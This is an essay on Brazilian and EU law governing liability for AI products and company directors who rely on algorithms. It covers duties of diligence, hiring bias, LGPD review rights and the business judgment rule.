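Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control, though member states may restrict this defence. The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective.

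A supplier in Brazil may do better to argue that unpredictability is an inherent risk of AI. An inherent-risk argument worked for the maker of Novalgina, a brand of the painkiller dipyrone, in the STJ's *Recurso Especial nº 1.402.929* (2023). The court accepted that the drug had caused Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, but treated the reaction as an inherent risk of the medicine and found no defect. A manufacturer may therefore be liable for a danger that nobody could have known about but not for a known one. This makes some sense, because a patient who has been told about a danger can weigh it before taking the drug.

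An AI supplier might therefore print a warning that its product learns and may behave unexpectedly. That would be Campos's argument in another form, but the warning would be much less useful than a good medicine leaflet, which lists the reaction and the symptoms to watch for. The wheelchair user would not have learned from such a warning to avoid stairs.

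## Fault, opacity and company directors who rely on AI

Care makes little difference in most consumer claims against suppliers, but it usually decides whether a company director must pay personally. The case Teffé and Medon develop most fully is one in which a director leaves a decision wholly or partly to an algorithm and someone suffers harm. The victim may be an outsider, an employee, a creditor or the company itself.

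Teffé and Medon concentrate on companies' use of AI for internal decisions, such as whom to hire, where to invest and which firms to deal with. They set aside external uses, such as chatbots that answer customers. Companies buy these systems on the promise that a machine chooses more efficiently and impartially than a person. Teffé and Medon doubt the impartiality, since people supply at least the initial data.

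### Why a director pays only for fault

The Corporations Law, Law 6.404 of 1976, governs Brazilian corporations, while the Civil Code governs most smaller companies. Both statutes call a director an *administrador*, a term that covers executives as well as board members.

Under the duty of diligence in Article 153 of the Corporations Law, directors must work with the care that an active and honest person usually gives to their own business. The steelmaker Usiminas reproduces this wording in *Responsabilidades do Conselheiro* (2024). Article 1.011 of the Civil Code sets the same standard.

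Under article 158 of the Corporations Law, directors are not personally liable for regular acts of management, because these count as the company's acts. They are liable, however, for harm they cause by acting within their powers but with fault or intent, or by violating the law or the company's bylaws. Article 1.016 of the Civil Code makes directors jointly and severally liable, to the company and to injured third parties, for fault in performing their functions.

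Directors' liability is fault-based, and the judge compares the director's conduct with the duties of diligence and loyalty. Teffé and Medon defend the rule by arguing that directors have to be able to take some risks without fearing for their own property. Otherwise they would manage too timidly and few people would want the job.

### Choosing, feeding and monitoring the system

Ana Frazão, a commercial law scholar, wrote the chapter on directors that follows Teffé and Medon's in Frazão and Mulholland's collection. She divides breaches of diligence into fault in choosing the technology and fault in failing to monitor it or misusing it. Teffé and Medon also hold directors responsible for how they choose and monitor the technology. They add that fault can lie in the data the company feeds the system, in following its proposals uncritically, and in disregarding them.

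A director has to make sure an AI system is suited to the job, somewhat as they would make sure an expert adviser is qualified. A director who buys a résumé-screening program after a sales demonstration, without asking whether anyone has tested it on applicants like the company's own, has probably not done so.

Teffé and Medon take their example of bad data from the American writer McKenzie Raub's 2018 article on hiring. To pick good employees, a program needs a measurable definition of "good", such as higher sales or longer service, and the choice of measure is subjective. The company's past hiring decisions then enter the training data, along with any prejudice behind them.

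Suppose a firm trains its hiring program to look for applicants who are likely to stay at least five years. For a long time its managers promoted men over women, so many women left. The program may learn to mark down female applicants, although nobody told it to and the measure looked neutral.

Teffé and Medon conclude that the data are at least as important as the algorithm, and that directors, employees and representatives who supply poor data may be liable. A director will rarely handle the data personally, so the fault will more often lie in failing to have someone check them. Even good data may not be enough, because sorting people into groups can itself discriminate unintentionally, as the Brazilian scholar Danilo Doneda and his co-authors argue in a passage Teffé and Medon quote.

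A company may still present the result as objective. Teffé and Medon call this "mathwashing", a term they take from the American law professor Elizabeth Joh. It refers to the assumption that a model contains no subjectivity because it involves mathematics. In the hiring example, the director could not escape blame by saying that the program only performed calculations.

Monitoring matters because a system can cause harm even if the company bought it carefully. In Frazão's example, rival companies' pricing programs may adjust to one another's prices until the companies are in effect running a cartel, even though their executives have never met. Frazão sees a breach of diligence if a company does not monitor its software's results and act to prevent this.

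The same approach works for hiring. If 200 men and 200 women with similar experience apply and the program shortlists 40 men and 10 women, the director has good reason to investigate, even if nobody can explain any single rejection.

Clarice Coimbra argues in CONPEDI's *Direito, governança e novas tecnologias IV* (2026), a volume of conference papers, that companies need a structured risk assessment before they use AI for sensitive purposes, such as granting credit, setting prices, selecting staff or monitoring conduct. In her view, approving a high-impact system without one breaches article 153. The article does not mention risk assessments, but it is hard to see how a careful person could approve hiring software without asking whom it might wrongly reject.

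### How much a director must understand

Teffé and Medon borrow the "black box" metaphor from the American law professor Frank Pasquale, who wrote about secret algorithms that control money and information. A system may be opaque because even its makers cannot trace how it reached a result, or because they keep its workings secret. Teffé and Medon want directors to push for more transparency while respecting legitimate business secrets, and to learn what a system takes into account and what its limits are.

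Frazão is stricter. In a 2018 article that they quote, she argues that a company commits an unlawful act, even without intent, if it adopts an algorithm without knowing how it acts, because an uninformed decision breaches the duty of diligence. Both the company and its managers could be liable. On this view, it does not help a director much to argue that nobody could see inside the system, because the director could then be asked why they bought it.

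Taken literally, this would rule out much of current AI, since nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces each result. A more workable reading is that the director must know what the system is for, what data it was trained on, and how often and in which cases it errs. Frazão seems to have moved in that direction. According to Coimbra, she and her co-authors wrote in 2025 that directors remain personally responsible for decisions made with the help of AI and must have at least a minimal understanding of its basis and limitations.

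The need for a causal link also limits directors' liability. Suppose a director negligently asked no questions about a program, but the answers would have satisfied any careful buyer. The company would have bought the program anyway, so it is doubtful that the negligence caused the harm.

Teffé and Medon also ask whether a director may delegate a decision completely to a machine or only use it as an adviser, and leave the question open. Coimbra offers an answer in her paper for CONPEDI, based on article 139 of the Corporations Law, which bars management bodies from transferring their legal powers to another body. She extends the bar to unrestricted delegation to automated systems. This is an argument by analogy, because a program is not a corporate body. The analogy is persuasive for a board that lets software set the company's strategy, but much less so for a credit department that lets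 software approve small loans within limits the board has set.

### What a rejected applicant can prove

The job applicant in the hiring example sees only a rejection, and the program's opacity makes it hard for her to show why it rejected her. Opacity is less of an obstacle to proving that a director lacked care, because board minutes, the purchase contract, test reports and earlier complaints can show whether anyone asked sensible questions. But those documents are inside the company, and she needs them to prove fault. If she can show that the director violated the law or the bylaws, some commentators think the director should then have to disprove fault.

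The General Data Protection Law (LGPD), Law 13.709 of 2018, gives people another way to get information. Under article 20, a person can ask for a review of a decision that affects her interests if a company made it solely by automated processing of personal data. On request, the company must also give her clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to trade secrecy. Some scholars see this as a "right to explanation".

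The original law provided for review by a human. A provisional measure removed those words in December 2018, and in 2019 Congress tried to restore human review through a new paragraph that left the details to the data protection authority. President Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July. Teffé and Medon quote the journalist Cristina De Luca, who reported that Brasscom, a technology industry association, had lobbied against mandatory human review on the grounds that it would harm start-ups. De Luca thought it made no sense to let one algorithm review another's decision.

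The veto still stands in the updated text of Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), which includes notes on legislation from 2025. Silva and Silva point out in *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas* that the law does not expressly say who should carry out the review. A company can therefore argue that running the application through a second program is enough. The European Union's data protection regulation, by contrast, provides for human intervention. Maranhão and a co-author attribute the differences between the two systems partly to the Brazilian legislature's choice of a right to review.

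Senator Mecias de Jesus's amendment to the AI bill would require developers, distributors and deployers to prevent abuses of workers' rights and ensure human review of algorithmic decisions affecting those rights, according to a Senado Federal report.

Article 20 has two other weaknesses. First, it covers only decisions made *solely* by automated processing, so a company might avoid it by having a recruiter glance at the ranking and click "approve". A court should check whether the recruiter really considered the application. Second, if the company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the data protection authority is allowed but not required to audit the system for discrimination.

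A claim for compensation under the LGPD may help the applicant more than a review. Articles 42 and 43 make a company that controls personal data liable for harm it causes by violating data protection law. Once she has shown that the company's processing harmed her, the company escapes liability only by proving that it did not carry out the processing, that it did not violate data protection law, or that she or a third party was solely to blame. The judge may also reverse the burden of proof on other points if her claim is plausible or if proving it would be excessively hard for her.

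### When a careful director's system causes harm

Teffé and Medon adopt Frazão's view that a decision delegated to AI remains the director's decision, and that the director can be personally liable for it. They also write that a director who properly fulfils the duty of diligence is not liable even if the AI causes harm. These positions are compatible. A director cannot blame the program, much as a director cannot blame a junior analyst for a report that the director chose to act on, but the judge must still decide whether the director was careless in relying on the program.

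The second position follows because the director has what lawyers call a duty of means, which requires a careful process but not a good result. Suppose the hiring director commissioned independent tests, had the training data checked and reviewed the shortlists every month. A software update then introduces a bias against women, and the director suspends the program as soon as the next monthly review reveals the bias. On Teffé and Medon's approach, the director owes no compensation to the twelve women who have already lost their chance of an interview.

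The company may still have to compensate them. It controlled the data, and unlawful discrimination violates the LGPD, so the director's diligence would not by itself be a defence for the company. If the system had injured customers instead, the company could be strictly liable under the CDC. Teffé and Medon also say that companies have their own duty to organize themselves properly, with controls to keep their activities lawful and monitor their risks. A company can breach that duty even if the claimant cannot identify a careless director.

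This division of liability is reasonable as long as the company can pay. If it is insolvent, the women may get nothing, and they will have a strong incentive to look for fault in the director's conduct.

### Blame for following and for ignoring the system

In Teffé and Medon's example of disregarding AI, a company decides that an algorithm must vet its potential business partners. The program ranks firms by criteria set in advance and flags the unsuitable ones. A director does business with a firm that the program rated low, and harm follows. Teffé and Medon suggest that the director could be liable for going against the rating.

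A director can therefore face blame for following a bad recommendation and for ignoring a good one. Hindsight makes this worse, because after a supplier collapses, the warning seems obvious. Directors might then be safest if they always follow the program's recommendations, which is the uncritical reliance that Teffé and Medon criticize.

The example is less troubling than it first seems, because the company had required the algorithm's approval. By going against the algorithm, the director also bypassed an internal control. That decision would be much easier to defend if the company had treated the ranking as advice.

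The program's record matters too. Suppose the company has dealt with 50 firms that the program rated badly, and 15 of them failed within a year, compared with 2 of the 50 it rated well. A bad rating is then a serious warning, even though most badly rated firms survived. A director might reasonably go ahead after obtaining a bank guarantee and recording the reasons, but going ahead because the supplier's owner is an old friend would be much harder to justify.

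Article 159, paragraph 6, of the Corporations Law allows a judge to excuse a director who acted in good faith and in the company's interest. Many Brazilian lawyers connect this provision with the American business judgment rule, under which courts generally do not second-guess an informed, honest and disinterested business decision. Tucci (2023), in *Business Judgment Rule under the Brazil legal system*, locates the rule in article 158 and the articles that follow. She regards the securities regulator, the Comissão de Valores Mobiliários (CVM), as the leading body in developing it in Brazil.

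Paragraph 6 does not expressly require an informed decision, so read alone it could excuse a director who sincerely trusted a program without knowing anything about it. The business judgment rule would not excuse that director, and Teffé and Medon likewise list informed, considered and disinterested decisions among the signs of diligence. Read together with that rule, paragraph 6 eases the dilemma, because a director could follow or reject the ranking as long as there were good reasons at the time. It would give little protection to a director who never checked the program's results, because that director would not have made a business judgment.

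The protection is also less certain when an outsider sues. Article 159 deals mainly with the company's claim against its director, and paragraph 7 preserves the separate claims of shareholders and third parties whom the director harmed directly. A victim could argue that acting in the company's interest is no excuse for harming her. Directors of limited companies may not have the protection at all, because the Civil Code has no equivalent of paragraph 6 and the Corporations Law does not automatically apply to those companies.

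Directors have little AI-specific case law to guide them. Reis and Guerra (2026), in *IA em uso, governança em pauta*, note that the US securities regulator has punished companies since 2024 for exaggerating their use of AI, and that the CVM has no equivalent decisions. The two lawyers believe that using AI increases directors' responsibility, though it would be more accurate to say that it gives a careful director more to check under the same article 153 standard. They propose a CVM rule with minimum requirements for governance, transparency and internal controls, which would at least give directors a list to work from.

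Such a list could also make it too easy to treat any missing document as a breach of diligence. João Accioly (2025), a CVM board member, raised a similar concern in a case unrelated to AI, where he disagreed with convicting someone of a breach of diligence over a registration form. He thought the accusation stretched the diligence required of directors too far. A missing AI policy should count against a director only if a careful person would have seen the need for one, and the director should have to pay compensation only if the lack of a policy contributed to the harm.
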